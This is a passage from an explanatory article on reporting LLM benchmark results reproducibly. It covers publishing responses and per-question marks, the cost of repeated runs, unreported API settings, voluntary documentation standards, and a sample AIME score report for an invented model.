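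| Difference between two reports | What a reader with both sets of responses can do |
|---|---|
| Different graders | grade both sets with the same program |
| pass@1 and a majority vote | recalculate both scores as pass@1 |
| Credit or no credit for answers before the cutoff | apply one rule to both |
| Output limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens | cut the longer responses at 16,000 tokens |
| 29 problems and 30 problems | score only the shared problems |
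| Different prompts, temperatures or reasoning effort | nothing, without new responses |

Long responses can be cut to 16,000 tokens to simulate a lower output limit, because the limit normally isn't part of the prompt and so doesn't affect the tokens generated before it. Responses that stopped at 16,000 tokens can't be used to simulate a higher limit, because how they would have continued is unknown.

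Responses also allow a paired comparison, which needs only a table marking each model's answer to each question as right or wrong. For 64 runs of AIME, the table would contain only 1,920 marks per model, so a paper could publish it even if the full responses were too large or too sensitive to share. Readers could also use the table to check whether supposedly independent runs produced suspiciously similar results, as happened when evaluators reused a seed.

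Batzner and colleagues tested how much can be learned from individual responses by re-running three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, and comparing each new response with the published one. On one test, the two runs used the same instructions for building the test but got different questions, because a software change had altered the order of the rows from which the program picked its examples. On another, the published responses from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new ones contained text and scored slightly above zero.

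The responses showed that the first problem came from the question file and the second from how the model was run. An average score would have shown only that the results differed. Some smaller disagreements remained unexplained because the records lacked details about the software that served the model.

Published responses often repeat the question, so they can put test material into future training data. This matters little for AIME and MATH-500, whose questions are already public, but more for GPQA-Diamond. To avoid this, an evaluator could publish only the option the model chose, identified by its position in the original file. Others could then pair the results by question and recalculate the score if experts correct the answer key, but they couldn't check whether the parser had extracted the right letter.

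Commercial developers may also hide a model's reasoning and return only the final answer, which is still enough for grading and pairing. The token count, if the provider reports it, helps show whether the model used the intended reasoning effort.

### Cost, hidden settings and voluntary adoption

Repeated runs cost money, especially with models that produce long answers. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in their database would cost between about $4,000 and $370,000. They call this conservative, and it is far too low for reasoning models because they assume 20 output tokens per question and 1,000 questions per test, or 20,000 tokens per test. One run of AIME's 30 questions at 10,700 tokens per answer produces about 321,000 tokens, 16 times as many.

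At the estimate's middle price of $15 per million output tokens, 64 runs of AIME with such a model would cost about $310, and ten runs about $48. These amounts are small for a company that trains its own models, but a university group comparing ten models on three exams would need about $9,000 to run each model 64 times on each exam.

Expense is a good reason to do fewer runs, but not to omit how many were done. Reporting "five runs, standard deviation 5.9 points" requires no extra runs and shows the reader that a two-point gain is weak evidence. Groups can also save money by reusing responses that another group has published from a common baseline, provided they test their own models with the same prompt and settings.

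Evaluators who use a commercial API can't find out everything about how the model ran, because the provider may not reveal the hardware, a hidden system message or a recent change to the model. They can still record the date, the provider, the model identifier and every setting they requested. If they left the temperature at its default, writing "provider's default" is more useful than leaving the field blank.

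However, a model doesn't always receive the setting that was requested. In one case, OpenRouter failed to pass on the reasoning effort. Token counts for each response could have exposed that error, since a model normally writes much more at high effort than at low.

No one is required to follow any of the proposals. NIST's draft is voluntary, and the database depends on contributions. Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have rarely adopted earlier documentation forms, which evaluators had to fill in by hand. The database avoids some of that work by automatically converting logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and the UK government's Inspect AI. Converters can copy only what the logs contain, and groups that use LightEval or their own scripts still need one.

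Journals, conferences and leaderboards are better placed than the database to enforce reporting standards, because they can refuse results submitted without their settings. Requiring those settings would be reasonable for new papers on AIME, since researchers know the temperature and output limit when they run the test. The same requirement would suit a historical database poorly, because it would remove most of the evidence about past practice.

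Full disclosure doesn't make two scores comparable. OpenThinker-32B and LIMO both report their settings, so readers know that the comparison is unreliable, but they can't calculate what LIMO would have scored at OpenThinker-32B's temperature. Someone has to run LIMO again at that temperature, which is possible because the settings were published.

A well-documented evaluation can be a bad one. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present complete documentation as proof of quality, so their website doesn't give grades. If a paper published every setting of a single run but used a parser that missed a third of the right answers, its score would be wrong, though others could find out why.

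### A report of one AIME score

The following example reports an invented model's score in a way that would meet the main recommendations. Italics mark details that a real paper would fill in. The counts of cut-off and unreadable responses help readers judge whether the model got better at mathematics or only at finishing and boxing its answers.

> Example-7B scores 42.9% on AIME 2025 (avg@32, 412 of 960 answers). Base-7B, from which we trained it, scores 37.9% (364 of 960) under the same conditions. The paired difference is 5.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 8.8. As an estimate of accuracy on similar problems, Example-7B's score has a 95% interval from 29% to 56%. We used all thirty questions from *file and revision*, with diagrams given as drawing code. Each of the 32 runs had a different seed. Both models received the question in their own chat template, followed by "Please reason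 step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}". We set the temperature to 0.6, top-p to 0.95 and the output limit to 32,768 tokens, as the developer of Base-7B recommends. Neither model had tools. We chose the training settings and the final version of Example-7B on AIME 2023, before testing it on AIME 2025. We ran both models in BF16 on one A100 GPU with *software and version*. *Harness and version* extracted the last boxed answer after the reasoning, and *grader, version and configuration* compared it with the answer key. We counted responses as wrong if they reached the output limit (38 for Example-7B, 61 for Base-7B) or had no readable answer (5 and 9). All 1,920 responses, with their grades and token counts, are available at *address*.
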